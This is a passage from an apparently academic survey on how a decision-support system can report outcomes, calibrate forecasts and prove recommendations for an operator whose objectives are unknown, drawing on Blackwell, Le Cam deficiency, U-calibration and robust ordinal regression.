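Words for probabilities merge cases in the same way. Suppose an action carries a risk of 0.05 half the time and 0.15 the other half, and the system describes both as "low risk". Acting is worth the operator's benefit minus the risk, and not acting is worth 0.

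An operator whose benefit is 0.12 should act when the risk is 0.05, gaining 0.07, but not when it is 0.15, because acting would then lose 0.03. With exact figures, they gain 0.07 half of the time, an average of 0.035. With "low risk", they know only that the risk averages 0.10, so they always act and gain an average of 0.02. That is 0.015, or more than 40%, less than they gain with exact figures. An operator whose benefit is 0.20 acts at either risk, so they lose nothing from the vaguer wording.

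An operator can also make the opposite mistake. With a benefit of 0.08, an operator who hears "low risk" never acts and gains nothing, when exact figures would have given them 0.015. The loss is largest, at 0.025, for a benefit of 0.10, and it disappears for benefits below 0.05 or above 0.15. A system can therefore merge two probabilities without loss if no operator in the objective set would change their decision somewhere between them, but phrases such as "low risk" are usually chosen long before anyone considers who will hear them.

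### How much an imperfect report can cost

Blackwell's theorem gives only a yes or a no, and for many pairs of reports it gives a no in both directions. In the 1960s Lucien Le Cam introduced a number that measures how far one report is from being able to replace another. Mariucci (2016), in *Le Cam Theory on the Comparison of Statistical Models*, defines this *deficiency* as follows:

δ(σ, σ′) = the smallest value, over all rules γ, of the largest distance between γσ(· | θ) and σ′(· | θ) over all states θ

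Here γσ is the imitation of σ′ produced by applying γ to the messages of σ. The distance is total variation, which is the largest difference, over all sets of messages, between a set's probability under γσ and its probability under σ′. If the deficiency is zero, σ′ is a garbling of σ.

If payoffs run from 0 to 1, an operator who gets σ instead of σ′ loses at most the deficiency δ(σ, σ′), whatever their objective. Wang shows that the worst loss over all decisions equals the deficiency, so the bound is exact. For payoffs on another scale, the bound is δ(σ, σ′) times the difference between the best and worst payoffs.

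Suppose a system always names one of the two risks, 0.05 or 0.15, but names the wrong one 5% of the time. Its deficiency relative to the exact report is 0.05. For the operator with a benefit of 0.12, payoffs run from −0.03 to 0.07, a range of 0.10, so the errors lower the average payoff by at most 0.005. The actual loss is 0.0025. The phrase "low risk" has a deficiency of 0.5, which allows a loss of up to 0.05, and this operator's actual loss is 0.015. A report that is wrong 5% of the time can therefore be more useful than one that is always true, provided the operator knows the error rate.

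Van Rooyen shows that a computer can find the deficiency for a finite list of states and messages by linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints. Mariucci notes that exact calculations are rare for continuous quantities and that statisticians usually look for upper bounds. The scale of an operator's payoffs is a more practical worry. If the payoffs include a fatal accident, their range is enormous, and even a tiny deficiency leaves room for a serious loss.

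### Forecasts for an operator whose payoffs are unknown

So far we have assumed that the system has the right probabilities. In practice it has to produce them, usually repeatedly, and someone has to judge whether they are good enough to act on. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) studies how to produce and judge forecasts when the user's payoffs are unknown.

In this setting, a forecaster announces the probability of an event in each of T rounds. An agent, here the operator, takes that probability at face value and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff for them before learning whether the event happens. Payoffs lie between −1 and 1. The agent's *regret* is the total they would have earned if the forecaster had announced the event's overall frequency, the *base rate*, in every round, minus the total they did earn. If regret grows more slowly than T, the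 average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

The usual way to judge forecasts is a *proper scoring rule*, a penalty that is smallest on average when the forecaster states the true probability. The best known is the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Every agent also defines a proper scoring rule. If a(p) is the action the agent takes on hearing p, and u is their payoff, the rule is

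ℓ(p, x) = −u(a(p), x)

The scoring rule defined by an agent's payoffs is proper because an agent who is told the true probability takes the action with the highest average payoff. Without knowing the payoffs, we therefore can't tell which scoring rule applies.

Optimizing forecasts for one scoring rule does not work for everyone. Suppose an event happens on 50 of 100 days. A forecaster always says either 0% or 100%, and is right on 40 of the days when the event happens and 40 of the days when it doesn't. The forecaster's total Brier penalty is 20, compared with 25 for saying 50% every day. Suppose also that an agent must bet each day. A bet on the event wins 0.9 if it happens and loses 0.1 if it doesn't, while a bet against it wins 0.1 if it doesn't happen and loses 0.9 if it does. With a forecast of 50% every day, the agent always bets on the event and earns 40. With the better-scoring forecasts,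 the agent bets against the event whenever the forecast is 0% and earns only 30.

These forecasts were informative but overconfident. On the days with a forecast of 0%, the event happened one time in five, but this agent should bet against the event only if its probability is below 10%. If the forecaster had said 20% and 80% instead, the agent would have bet on the event every day and earned 40. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that for every bounded proper scoring rule, there are forecasts that do no worse than the base rate by that rule but cost some other agent an amount that grows in proportion to T.

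Forecasts are *calibrated* if, for example, the event happens on about 30% of the occasions when the forecaster says 30%. The calibration error is the sum, over every probability the forecaster uses, of the gap between the expected and actual number of events. Calibration protects every agent, because no agent's regret can exceed four times this error. But the error is hard to keep small, and it can be large even when no agent is worse off. If a forecaster says 50% every day for an event that happens half the time, moving each forecast by a different tiny amount towards the true outcome makes the calibration error large, even though the forecasts become more accurate.

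*U-calibration* measures the harm directly with U-calibration error, which is the largest regret under any bounded proper scoring rule and so the largest regret of any agent with bounded payoffs. Kleinberg and colleagues give a forecasting method that keeps the expected error below a constant times √T over T forecasts, whatever the sequence of events. Ignoring the constant, that is 0.01 per forecast over 10,000 forecasts and 0.001 per forecast over a million. Agents would get the same rate by watching the outcomes themselves and running learning algorithms designed for their own payoffs. Calibration error cannot shrink this fast in the worst case.

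For events with two outcomes, a system can estimate the U-calibration error by looking only at agents who choose between two actions and switch at a single threshold. The worst regret among these agents, suitably scaled, is at least half the U-calibration error. The operator with a benefit of 0.12 is one of these agents and switches at a risk of 0.12. With more than two outcomes, forecasts can be well calibrated for each outcome separately, such as "early", "on time" and "late", and still cause large regret for someone whose choice depends on all of them.

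The guarantee does not ensure that forecasts distinguish a dangerous trip from a safe one. A forecaster who announces the base rate every day has a U-calibration error of zero. In the risk example, that means reporting "10%" on every occasion, which leaves the operator with a benefit of 0.12 just as badly off as "low risk" does. Low U-calibration error means only that taking the forecasts at face value does little harm compared with knowing the base rate. A system also needs the ability to tell dangerous trips from safe ones, which Blackwell's comparison addresses.

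Qiao and Zhao (2025) also show, in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can sometimes lower their U-calibration error by misstating them, in particular by exaggerating their uncertainty. Even when forecasting T independent events, an honest forecaster can have an expected error of order √T while one who hedges has almost none. They also prove that no measure can at once limit every agent's regret, give a small error to someone who says 50% for each toss of a fair coin, and avoid strongly rewarding misreporting. The conflict arises because a tiny change in a forecast can cross a threshold and reverse an agent's decision.

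Their alternative, *step calibration error*, takes all forecasts at or below a given level and compares the expected number of events with the number that occurred. It repeats this for every level, and the error is the largest gap. For example, if a system made 200 forecasts of 5% and none lower, it predicted 10 events, and if 16 occurred, the gap at that level is 6. This measure still limits every agent's regret. A version that averages over random subsets of the rounds also leaves little to gain from misreporting, as long as the true probabilities vary with a little random noise, which keeps them from falling exactly on someone's threshold. One forecasting method keeps the error near √T over T rounds, up to a logarithmic factor.

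*Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses a drawback of earlier U-calibration methods for agents who need less protection, such as a depot manager who adjusts a stock level gradually instead of switching at a threshold. For a smooth penalty such as the Brier score, forecasting the average outcome so far keeps regret near the logarithm of T, the number of rounds, which is about 9 for 10,000 rounds. The earlier methods add random noise to their forecasts, so their regret is of order √T even here. If an event never happens, the original two-outcome method still forecasts it with certainty at least 12% of the time during roughly the first √T rounds. With 10,000 rounds planned, that means at least a dozen false certainties among the first hundred or so forecasts.

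The new method shrinks the noise roughly in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the round number. This keeps regret near √T for every bounded agent and near log T for the smooth ones. For events with more than two outcomes, the method draws its noise from a region inside the set of valid probabilities, so it never reports a negative probability.

All of these methods still report a number drawn at random around an estimate. The randomness protects against outcomes chosen to make the forecaster wrong, but road traffic outcomes presumably aren't chosen that way. It also makes the forecast unfaithful as an explanation, because the reported number is not what the system actually predicts. It seems better for a system to report its own estimate and to use U-calibration or step calibration as a check on past forecasts. Qiao and Zhao show that rewarding the system for a low U-calibration error would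 give it a reason to hedge.

### Choosing what to mention

Operators have limited attention, so a system often has to choose what to tell them. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* studies this choice in a game called signaling bandits, where every action has some value and the speaker gives the listener partial information to guide their choice. In David Lewis's older signaling games, only one action earns anything, so the speaker can simply point to it.

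Harding and colleagues add a price for each message. In their model, a speaker chooses message m with a probability proportional to

exp(β · [U(m) − cost(m)])

U(m) is the reward the speaker expects the listener to earn after hearing m. The cost covers the message's length, obscurity and complexity. β sets how reliably the speaker picks the message with the highest U(m) minus cost, and when β is very large, the speaker always picks it.

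In the van example, suppose that reading each column subtracts some fraction of a point from the operator's result, and that all weightings are equally likely. The full table is best if that penalty is less than about 0.04 points per column. Between 0.04 and 0.33 points, reporting only speed and safety is best, and above 0.33, reporting only speed is best. But an operator who hears only about speed always picks A, so the report becomes a recommendation that fails every safety-minded operator. Averaging over operators again hides this failure. The system could instead limit the worst loss to any operator, which is at most 1 point if the report drops economy and up to 3 if it also drops safety.

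Omitting an outcome can also give the operator a false belief about it. Harding and colleagues distinguish a literal listener, who learns only that the message is true, from a *pragmatic* listener, who also asks why the speaker chose it. Told only that A is faster and cheaper, a literal listener learns nothing about safety. A pragmatic listener reasons that a cooperative speaker would have mentioned safety if it mattered, and wrongly concludes that the plans are about equally safe. A short warning such as "the plans also differ on safety" would prevent this, and the operator could then ask for the scores.

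The operator can also choose which short report to read. Wang analyses the case where someone learns what decision they face, picks one source from a set, and acts on that source alone. In the three-state example, the reports "early or not" and "late or not" form such a set. For every operator, choosing between them is at least as good as using a service that picks one at random and discloses which, although neither report alone is. In general, by Wang's main theorem, a set of sources is at least as good as a given report for every decision exactly when some fixed lottery over the sources, with the chosen source disclosed, is at least as informative as that report.

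This means that an operator can use their objective without revealing it to the explanation system. If the operator with weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 can ask for two columns, they will presumably ask for speed and safety, which lead them to B. But operators have to know their priorities before choosing columns, and some discover that safety matters to them only when they see that an option scores 4 on it.

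"Why" questions need a different kind of selection, because the answer names a cause. Harding and colleagues use the example of a thatched house that burns down during a drought. Bob, a neighbour who also has a thatched roof, asks why. He considers four possibilities equally likely: that thatch alone causes such fires, that drought alone does, that it takes both, or that either is enough. "Because of the thatch" rules out drought alone, so Bob now knows that his own roof is a hazard and that he should replace it. "Because of the drought" could be just as true, but it only lowers the probability that thatch matters from three quarters to two thirds, so Bob still doesn't know whether to replace his roof.

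When the speaker doesn't know what the listener will do with the answer, Harding and colleagues assume a general-purpose task, the *manipulation game*. The listener picks one factor to change and scores a point in each possible circumstance where changing it would change the fact in question. A good answer helps the listener find the factor that works most often. If asked why plan A scores only 4 on safety, a system following this idea would first mention an unprotected junction that the van could avoid, and only then the weather. That seems a sensible default when the objective is unknown, since people with very different goals can use information about a factor they can change. But the listener scores for any change to the outcome, wanted or not, and the game ignores the drawbacks of making the change.

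### Where full reporting fails

Length is the most obvious limit. Three plans with three scores each make nine numbers, but twenty routes with twelve attributes each make 240, and adding probabilities multiplies them again. Blackwell's theorem leaves out the effort of reading, so it always favours the longer report. The speaker models correct this by penalising length. However, Harding and colleagues assume that a listener who makes the effort to process a message understands it correctly, and an operator can misunderstand a long or technical report even after making that effort.

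Blackwell's operator knows how likely each message is in each state, and so knows exactly what every message means. Someone who has never seen the safety scale does not know whether a 4 means one minor scrape a year or one serious crash. Even a familiar scale can mislead. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* retells an example by Lagziel and Lehrer about a journal editor who relies on referees' grades. A grade is exactly right 80% of the time and otherwise two steps too high or too low. If the editor accepts only papers rated A or better, their true quality averages close to B+. If the editor also accepts papers rated A−, the average rises to A−. Excellent papers are so rare that many of the highest grades go to overrated ones. An operator who does not know how common each quality is would go wrong by assuming that a higher score means a better paper. The remedy is to report what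 the score implies, such as an expected quality or a probability, instead of the raw score.

Some operators understand the numbers but do not update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) draws on a result by Whitmeyer that covers a broad class of other updating rules. Under each of these rules, a more informative report leaves the person worse off in at least one decision, judged by the true probabilities.

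The risk example shows how this can happen. Suppose an operator treats a reported risk of 0.15 as 0.30, but reads 0.05 and an average of 0.10 correctly. If their benefit from acting is 0.20, they should always act. Told only "low risk", they do, and gain 0.10 on average. Given the exact figures, they refuse whenever the risk is 0.15, and their average gain falls to 0.075. The same misreading does no harm to an operator whose benefit is 0.12, because that operator should refuse at 0.15 anyway, and the exact figures still raise their average gain from 0.02 to 0.035. Once operators misread probabilities, no single level of detail is best for all of them, and the system again needs information about their objectives.

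## Proving that one option is better under every compatible objective

A table of outcomes leaves the operator to compare the options. Many operators will want the system to compare them and explain why it recommends A when B is safer. The system may have enough information to do this without knowing the weights, as it does for A and B once the operator has said that speed matters at least as much as safety. Anyone can check the comparison by hand when there are three plans and one remark, but the system needs a procedure when there are forty options, twelve attributes and a dozen remarks. It must also explain the result in a way the operator can follow without seeing any weights.

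### Necessary and possible preference

*Ordinal regression* fits value functions to comparisons that a person has made, much as ordinary regression fits a line to data points. Older methods pick one function that fits. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, keep all of them, because most people have no basis for choosing among them. Researchers call this approach *robust ordinal regression*. Its value functions are additive:

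U(x) = u1(x1) + u2(x2) + … + un(xn)

Each ui gives the worth of a score on attribute i. It can have any shape, as long as a higher score is never worth less than a lower one. The weighted sum is the special case in which ui(xi) = wi·xi. The general form can also describe the operator who gains nothing from extra speed once the van is on time, since u1 can level off at that point.

A value function is *compatible* if it is consistent with everything the operator has said. Option a is *necessarily* at least as good as option b if U(a) ≥ U(b) for every compatible function, and *possibly* at least as good if U(a) ≥ U(b) for at least one. Before the operator says anything, the only necessary preferences are cases of *dominance*, where one option scores at least as well as another on every attribute, as A does against C. Each new comparison that dominance does not already settle adds necessary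 preferences and removes possible ones, so the two relations become more similar.

A necessary preference has a coverage of 100% whatever probabilities the system assigns to the objectives. A possible preference can have a coverage of zero. One example is "C is at least as good as A", which is a possible preference because the two plans tie when safety is all that matters.

Necessary preferences are also transitive, so if a is necessarily at least as good as b, and b is necessarily at least as good as c, then a is necessarily at least as good as c. This doesn't always hold for possible preferences. For example, a plan E might score 7, 3 and 5, one point below A on everything. E is possibly at least as good as B (if only speed counts), and B is possibly at least as good as A (if only safety counts), but no objective makes E as good as A. The two comparisons hold for operators with different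 objectives, so they can't be combined.

### The linear program and its dual

For the weighted sum, let d be the list of score differences between options a and b, and write each of the operator's statements as a list s_k in the same way. "Speed matters at least as much as safety" becomes (1, −1, 0), because it means that w1 − w2 ≥ 0. The system then solves

minimize d·w, subject to s_k·w ≥ 0 for every statement k, every wi ≥ 0, and w1 + … + wn = 1

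If the minimum is zero or more, a is necessarily at least as good as b. Maximizing instead shows whether a is possibly at least as good. In the general additive model, the unknowns are the worths of the scores that appear in the options or in the operator's statements, and the program stays linear.

For A against B, d is (3, −3, 1). Without any statement, the minimum weighted difference is −3, when all the weight is on safety. With the statement about speed and safety, the minimum is 0, when speed and safety each have half the weight. This makes the comparison certain, but telling operators that "the smallest possible difference is zero" would not help many of them.

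A better explanation comes from the *dual* of the program, a second problem built from the same numbers. By Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, the comparison holds under every compatible weighting exactly when there are numbers λk ≥ 0 and μi ≥ 0 such that

d = Σ λk·s_k + Σ μi·e_i

Here e_i stands for one extra point on attribute i and no other change. Such a sum is a proof because, under any compatible weighting, each s_k is worth at least zero (the operator said so) and each e_i is worth at least zero (more is never worse), so d is too. The lemma also shows that if no such sum exists, b is better under some compatible weighting. The system therefore always ends up with either a proof or a counterexample.

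In the van example, the sum is

(3, −3, 1) = 3 × (1, −1, 0) + (0, 0, 1)

The proof translates almost word for word into an explanation for the operator: "A is 3 points faster than B, and B is 3 points safer. You said that speed matters to you at least as much as safety, so A's lead in speed makes up for its deficit in safety. A is also 1 point better on economy." The explanation contains no weights and depends on only one thing the operator said, which they can withdraw if they didn't mean it.

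Suppose the operator has said only that the trip scoring 6, 6 and 5 was better than the one scoring 4, 7 and 5. That statement is (2, −1, 0). To cover B's three-point lead in safety, the system would have to count the statement at least three times, but three copies use up six points of speed and A leads by only three, so no sum exists. The linear program gives a minimum of −1, at a weighting of one third on speed and two thirds on safety. The system can report that too, by saying, "I can't tell whether A is better for you. If safety matters twice as much to you as speed, and economy not at all, B is one point better." An operator with those priorities then knows to take B.

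Counting a statement three times assumes that every point on a scale is worth the same. In the general additive model, the first proof fails if the operator has only compared one point of speed with one point of safety. The operator would instead have to say that going from 5 to 8 on speed is worth at least as much as going from 4 to 7 on safety. This comparison is harder to make, but it holds even if a point of safety is worth more at the bottom of the scale than at the top.

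### Adding up the operator's own comparisons

Operators tend to compare whole options rather than attributes, and the same sums work for those comparisons. In *Comparing Options with Argument Schemes Powered by Cancellation*, Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues (2019) trace cancellation to Benjamin Franklin, who advised a friend to list the pros and cons of a decision and strike out those of equal weight. Their version strikes out only identical values, so nobody has to judge which pros and cons weigh the same. In their example, someone has made two comparisons between hotels.

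| | Preferred hotel | Other hotel |
|---|---|---|
| First comparison | 4 stars, no restaurant, 15 min commute, $180 | 2 stars, restaurant, 45 min commute, $50 |
| Second comparison | 4 stars, no restaurant, 45 min commute, $50 | 4 stars, restaurant, 15 min commute, $100 |

Across the two comparisons, both columns contain a 15-minute commute, a 45-minute commute, a price of $50 and a 4-star rating, so these cancel. That leaves 4 stars and $180 for the preferred hotels, and 2 stars and $100 for the others. The person chose the preferred hotels both times despite their having no restaurant, so the remaining difference in stars and price makes up for two missing restaurants. It must then also make up for one. So this person prefers a 4-star hotel without a restaurant at $180 to a 2-star hotel with one at $100, provided the commutes are equal. The argument needs no common scale for stars, minutes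 and dollars.

The paper proves that this kind of reasoning, with dominance added, yields exactly the necessary preferences of the additive model. In one example with six yes-or-no attributes, however, four statements add up to two copies of the conclusion, and no combination of statements gives exactly one.

There is often more than one proof. If the van's operator has also said that economy matters at least as much as safety, another proof is that (3, −3, 1) equals 2 × (1, −1, 0) + (0, −1, 1) + (1, 0, 0), but it uses two of the operator's statements where one is enough. In *Preferential reducts and constructs in robust multiple criteria ranking and sorting* (2014), Kadziński, Słowiński and colleagues look for a *preferential reduct*, a minimal set of the operator's statements that still implies the result. A reduct shows the operator which statements the recommendation depends on. Some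 operators will also want to see how those statements combine, which a reduct doesn't show, as Amoussou, Belahcene and colleagues point out in *Des explications transitives questionnables au service de l'élicitation de préférences additives* (2023).

A computer can quickly decide whether a comparison is necessary, but finding the shortest proof is much harder. The 2019 paper shows that this problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method guaranteed to stay fast as the number of statements grows. This hardly matters for the handful of remarks a real operator makes, but a system that has inferred hundreds of comparisons from past choices might have to use a short proof that isn't the shortest.

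### Chains of simple swaps

A proof that adds up six statements across ten attributes can be correct and still be unreadable. Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps*, break the comparison into steps. They start from the *even swaps* method of the 1990s, in which a person changes an option on one attribute and says what change on a second attribute would exactly make up for it. A few statements almost never imply exact equality, so they require only that each new option be no better than the last.

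A *preference swap* is a necessary preference between two options, each of which is better on at least one attribute. Its order is the number of attributes on which they differ. An explanation is a chain from the better option to the worse one in which each step is either dominance or a swap of order 2. Necessary preferences are transitive, so the chain proves that the first option is at least as good as the last. In the van example, A (8, 4, 6) is at least as good as an imaginary plan scoring (5, 7, 6), because the operator will give up three points of safety for three of speed. That plan is at least as good as B (5, 7, 5), because it is better on economy and equal on the rest.

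Their main example is someone choosing an office to rent. The first has a 45-minute commute, no gym, 450 square metres and a rent of €5,000. The second has a 15-minute commute, a gym, 180 square metres and a rent of €12,500. The person has already compared some imaginary offices, using two levels for each attribute: 15 or 50 minutes, gym or no gym, 400 or 200 square metres, €5,000 or €12,000. Their three comparisons amount to this:

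1. A short commute and a large office together outweigh a gym and a low rent together.
2. A low rent outweighs a gym and a large office together.
3. A gym and a large office together outweigh a short commute.

The second and third together imply that a low rent outweighs a short commute. Combined with the first, this implies that a large office outweighs a gym. These two results explain why the first office is at least as good. Paying €5,000 instead of €12,500 makes up for commuting 45 minutes instead of 15, and having 450 square metres instead of 180 makes up for having no gym.

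The comparisons still apply here, even though the real offices don't match the reference levels. The person accepts a commute of 50 minutes instead of 15 to save €7,000, so they will also accept one of 45 minutes to save €7,500. If the second office were only five minutes away, the system would have to withhold the claim, because the person has never said what a commute shorter than 15 minutes is worth to them.

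Some necessary preferences have no such chain. Compare an office with a short commute, a gym and a lot of space for €12,000 with one that has none of these for €5,000. The first comparison implies that the better-equipped office is necessarily at least as good, and one sentence is enough to explain why: "You said that a short commute and a large office outweigh a gym and a low rent together, so they certainly outweigh a low rent alone, and this office has a gym too." But no single advantage outweighs the low rent, so a chain of one-against-one swaps cannot start, and a system that can produce only chains could not explain this preference.

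### How long a chain can get

With three attributes, there is no limit to how long the shortest chain can be. Belahcene and colleagues prove this with a staircase of trade-offs. Suppose speed runs from 0 to 20, and safety and economy from 0 to 10. The operator says that going from 0 to 1 on speed is not worth a drop from 10 to 9 on safety, going from 1 to 2 is not worth a drop from 10 to 9 on economy, and going from 2 to 3 is not worth a drop from 9 to 8 on safety. The pattern continues, alternating between safety and economy, until speed reaches 20. So a plan scoring 0 on speed, 10 on safety and 10 on economy is at least as good as one scoring 20, 0 and 0, but the shortest chain between them has twenty steps, and longer scales give longer chains.

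The explanation is long because the worth of a point can vary along the scale, so no statement can replace another. The chain format is not really the cause, since a direct sum would also need all twenty statements. If every point of speed were worth the same, and likewise for safety and economy, two statements and two steps would be enough, from (0, 10, 10) to (10, 0, 10) and then to (20, 0, 0). A system can therefore shorten its explanations by assuming more about the operator, but the assumption may be false.

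The situation is much better when the operator's statements refer to only two levels of each attribute, as in the office example. A chain then exists exactly when the system can pair each disadvantage of the better option with a different advantage that outweighs it. To check this, the system solves one small linear program for each possible pair and then runs a standard matching algorithm. If a chain exists, there is one with at most n/2 + 2 options for n attributes (rounding n/2 down), including the two being compared, so twelve attributes need at most eight options. If each of the operator's statements trades one attribute against one other, every necessary preference has a chain. This is a good reason to ask operators to compare two attributes at two fixed levels, although the answers give less information about the values in between.

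The system can often reorder the steps, for instance to put the strongest argument first or start with something the operator said. Belahcene and colleagues suggest both orders but did not test either on people. They also did not test whether people find a chain of small steps easier to follow than one larger step.

### Steps that hold only for some operators

When no chain of necessary swaps exists, the system could fill the gap with a swap that the operator might well accept. Amoussou and colleagues call the resulting chain a *questionable* explanation. Its links can be necessary swaps or the operator's own comparisons, but at least one is a swap that the operator's statements don't imply. At least one compatible objective must make all the links true at once, because links that are each possible separately may not be possible together, as plan E showed. A 2024 journal version, *Questionable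 Stepwise Explanations for a Robust Additive Preference Model*, computes such chains with mixed-integer programming, a form of linear programming in which some unknowns must be whole numbers.

Ouerdane (2026), in *Shedding Light on Explainability of Decisions Stemming from Additive Decision Models*, gives an example with two hotels. One is close to the city and has wifi, but charges a high tourist tax and serves no breakfast. The other is far from the city and has no wifi, but charges a low tax and serves breakfast. The traveller's earlier comparisons imply that the first hotel is at least as good as the second. The questionable explanation is that the traveller prefers wifi to a low tax and might prefer a central location to breakfast. They have in effect stated the preference for wifi, but not the one for a central location.

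The traveller's comparisons imply that breakfast and wifi outweigh a pool and a sports hall, that a low tax and a pool outweigh a central location and a sports hall, and that a central location and a sports hall outweigh a low tax and breakfast. Adding the first two and counting the third twice shows that wifi and a central location outweigh a low tax and breakfast, which is the conclusion the system needs. The proof is valid for every compatible traveller, but it takes some concentration to follow, and it involves a pool and a sports hall even though both hotels have them.

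The easier explanation is false for some of these travellers. Suppose one values a low tax at 1, breakfast at 2, a central location at 1, wifi at 4, and the pool and the sports hall at 3 each. These values fit all the comparisons the traveller made, and the central hotel scores 2 points higher. But this traveller prefers breakfast to a central location. The central hotel scores higher because they value wifi so much, so the explanation gives the wrong reason for a correct conclusion.

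A questionable explanation is therefore unfaithful if it is offered as the system's reason. The system made its claim because every compatible objective agrees, but the explanation gives a reason that fits one of them, chosen because it makes the chain work. That brings back the single guess about the operator's objective that the method was supposed to avoid. It would also mislead the operator about the system's future behaviour. An operator who accepted the explanation would expect the system to rank a central hotel without breakfast above a distant one with breakfast, all else being equal, and the system has no grounds for doing so.

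The operator still ends up with the right hotel. Amoussou and colleagues also present the chain only as a potential proof, which the operator completes or rejects by judging the uncertain steps. Phrased as a conditional ("if you prefer a central location to breakfast, there is a simple reason to choose the first hotel"), the explanation is true for everyone, because the conclusion follows from the steps.

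The operator's reactions are then useful, since each yes or no provides a new comparison. In a worked example with eight options, Amoussou and colleagues start with five that could still be the best. After four explanations only one is left, although the imaginary operator rejects two of the eight steps. The example assumes that the operator never misjudges a step. It also leaves out what seems to be a real risk, that someone who rejects a step may also reject the conclusion, even though the conclusion is certain. A system that uses questionable steps should therefore mark them clearly and keep the full proof ready.

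### Larger steps when the weights are known

If the weights are known, arithmetic shows which option is better, but totals of 3,521 and 3,503 don't explain why one candidate beat another. In *Designing and computing explanations for comparisons inferred from an additive value model*, Ouerdane rightly disagrees with the many people who regard such results as self-evident. In work from 2026, Amoussou, Ouerdane and others propose *covering explanations*, which split the better option's advantages and disadvantages into small groups so that each disadvantage is in a group whose advantages outweigh it.

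Ouerdane illustrates this with two candidates who sat exams in seven subjects. After weighting, the first candidate is ahead by 126 points in biology, 40 in forensic pathology and 36 in genetics, and behind by 70 in chemistry, 60 in diagnosis and 54 in epidemiology. The two are level in anatomy. The first candidate is better overall because the lead in biology outweighs the deficits in diagnosis and epidemiology together (126 against 114), and the leads in forensic pathology and genetics together outweigh the deficit in chemistry (76 against 70). Matching each deficit with a single lead can't explain the result, because only the lead in biology is larger than any of the deficits.

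Each group may contain one advantage against several disadvantages, or several advantages against one disadvantage. Ouerdane considers two-against-two groups too demanding because the reader must weigh intensities on both sides at once. The earlier working paper *Step-wise Explanations for the Additive Model* acknowledges that requiring simple steps leaves some true comparisons without an explanation. Suppose an option has two advantages worth 5 each and two disadvantages worth 6 and 3. It is better by one point, but both advantages are needed to outweigh the 6, which leaves none to outweigh the 3.

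Comparisons without a covering explanation seem to be uncommon. With both kinds of group allowed, covering explanations exist for more than 90% of the comparisons in synthetic data, and the share appears to approach 100% as the number of criteria grows. In a medical application, the weights come from a logistic regression model that predicts whether a breast tumour is malignant from nine features of a tissue sample. More than 99% of the comparisons between patients' samples have an explanation. Because the weights belong to the model and not to the operator, these explanations concern what the system predicts, not the operator's objective.

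Deciding whether a covering explanation exists is NP-complete if a group may contain two advantages or two disadvantages. If each group is limited to one of each, it is the same easy matching problem as for swaps. The researchers solve the hard cases with integer programming. These percentages measure how often an explanation exists, not whether people understand it.

The percentages also don't apply to an operator whose weights are unknown, because a group that balances under one weighting may not balance under another. A system can still use groups if it tests each one with the linear program for necessary preference and keeps only those that pass. In the office example, a short commute and a large office together outweigh a low rent under every compatible objective. This single two-against-one step explains the comparison, which no chain of one-against-one swaps could do.

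### When attributes interact

All of these proofs assume that the worth of one attribute doesn't depend on the others. This lets the system cancel equal values and say "all else being equal". Real preferences can violate this assumption. A traveller might prefer breakfast to wifi in a hotel far from the city with nowhere else to eat, but wifi to breakfast in a central hotel with a café next door. No additive function fits both preferences, because the first requires breakfast to be worth more than wifi and the second requires the opposite.

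If the traveller states both preferences, the system will at least detect that something is wrong. It is more dangerous if they state only the first, because the system then "proves" that they would also prefer breakfast to wifi in the central hotel. That conclusion is false, even though the proof uses the traveller's own words and every step is valid in the model. One way to guard against this is to state the assumption in the explanation: "You preferred breakfast to wifi in the hotel outside the city. I'm assuming that the same is true in the centre."

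A system can also use a model in which some attributes interact. The *generalized additive* model, for example, gives a joint value to groups of attributes like location and breakfast. The traveller's preference for breakfast outside the city then implies nothing about the centre, so the system can prove less from the same remarks. The steps also get larger, since location and breakfast must change together. Belahcene and colleagues warn that some key properties of their swaps depend on the additive model, in particular the ability to look at two criteria at a time. These proofs don't cover hard limits, which are also outside the additive model.

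### When the operator's statements conflict

If no value function agrees with everything the operator has said, "better under every compatible objective" is true of any comparison at all, and the sums go wrong in the same way. Suppose the operator has said that speed matters at least as much as safety, and also that C is at least as good as A. The second statement is (−4, 0, −1), which is possible only if safety is all that matters, and this contradicts the first. The system can now write

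(−1, −3, 0) = (−4, 0, −1) + 3 × (1, −1, 0) + (0, 0, 1)

The left side is C minus B, so the system has "proved" that C is at least as good as B, even though C is slower, less safe and no more economical. A system therefore has to solve one more linear program first, to check that at least one objective is compatible.

A mistaken statement can lead the system to a wrong conclusion even if it contradicts nothing else the operator has said. If the operator has said only that C is at least as good as A, the only compatible weighting puts all the weight on safety, and the system concludes that B is at least as good as A. But the explanation shows that this conclusion depends on the operator's statement: "B is at least as good as C on every score, and you said that C is at least as good as A." An operator who had misread A's scores has a chance to notice the mistake, which they would not have if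 the system reported only that B was better under every compatible objective.

Greco and colleagues list three sources of conflict: the operator's preferences don't fit the additive model, the operator made a mistake, or the statements contradict each other because preferences are unstable or depend on a criterion that the model leaves out. Preferences can also take shape during the conversation. To locate the conflict, the system finds the fewest statements it can remove to leave at least one compatible value function. It then excludes that solution and searches again, which produces a list of alternative repairs for the operator to choose from. In the van example, the operator can withdraw either the statement about speed and safety or the one about C and A, because the calculation doesn't show which is the mistake.

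If the operator doesn't want to withdraw any statements, the system can allow a limited total error when it fits the value functions. Greco and colleagues note that the results will then fail to reproduce at least one of the operator's comparisons. A necessary preference computed this way is weaker than the term suggests, and an explanation would not be faithful if it cited a statement that the fitted functions don't fully match.

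Operators can also say how sure they are of each statement. The system starts with the statements the operator is certain of and adds the less certain ones in stages, recording the stage at which each comparison becomes necessary. If the operator is certain that speed matters at least as much as safety, "A is at least as good as B" holds from the first stage. If they only lean that way, it holds only from a later stage. A conclusion drawn from a chain of comparisons is at least as certain as the least certain comparison in the chain, so if the operator doubts the conclusion, the system can tell them which of their remarks to reconsider first.

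## Correcting a misunderstanding when the operator's picture of the task is unknown

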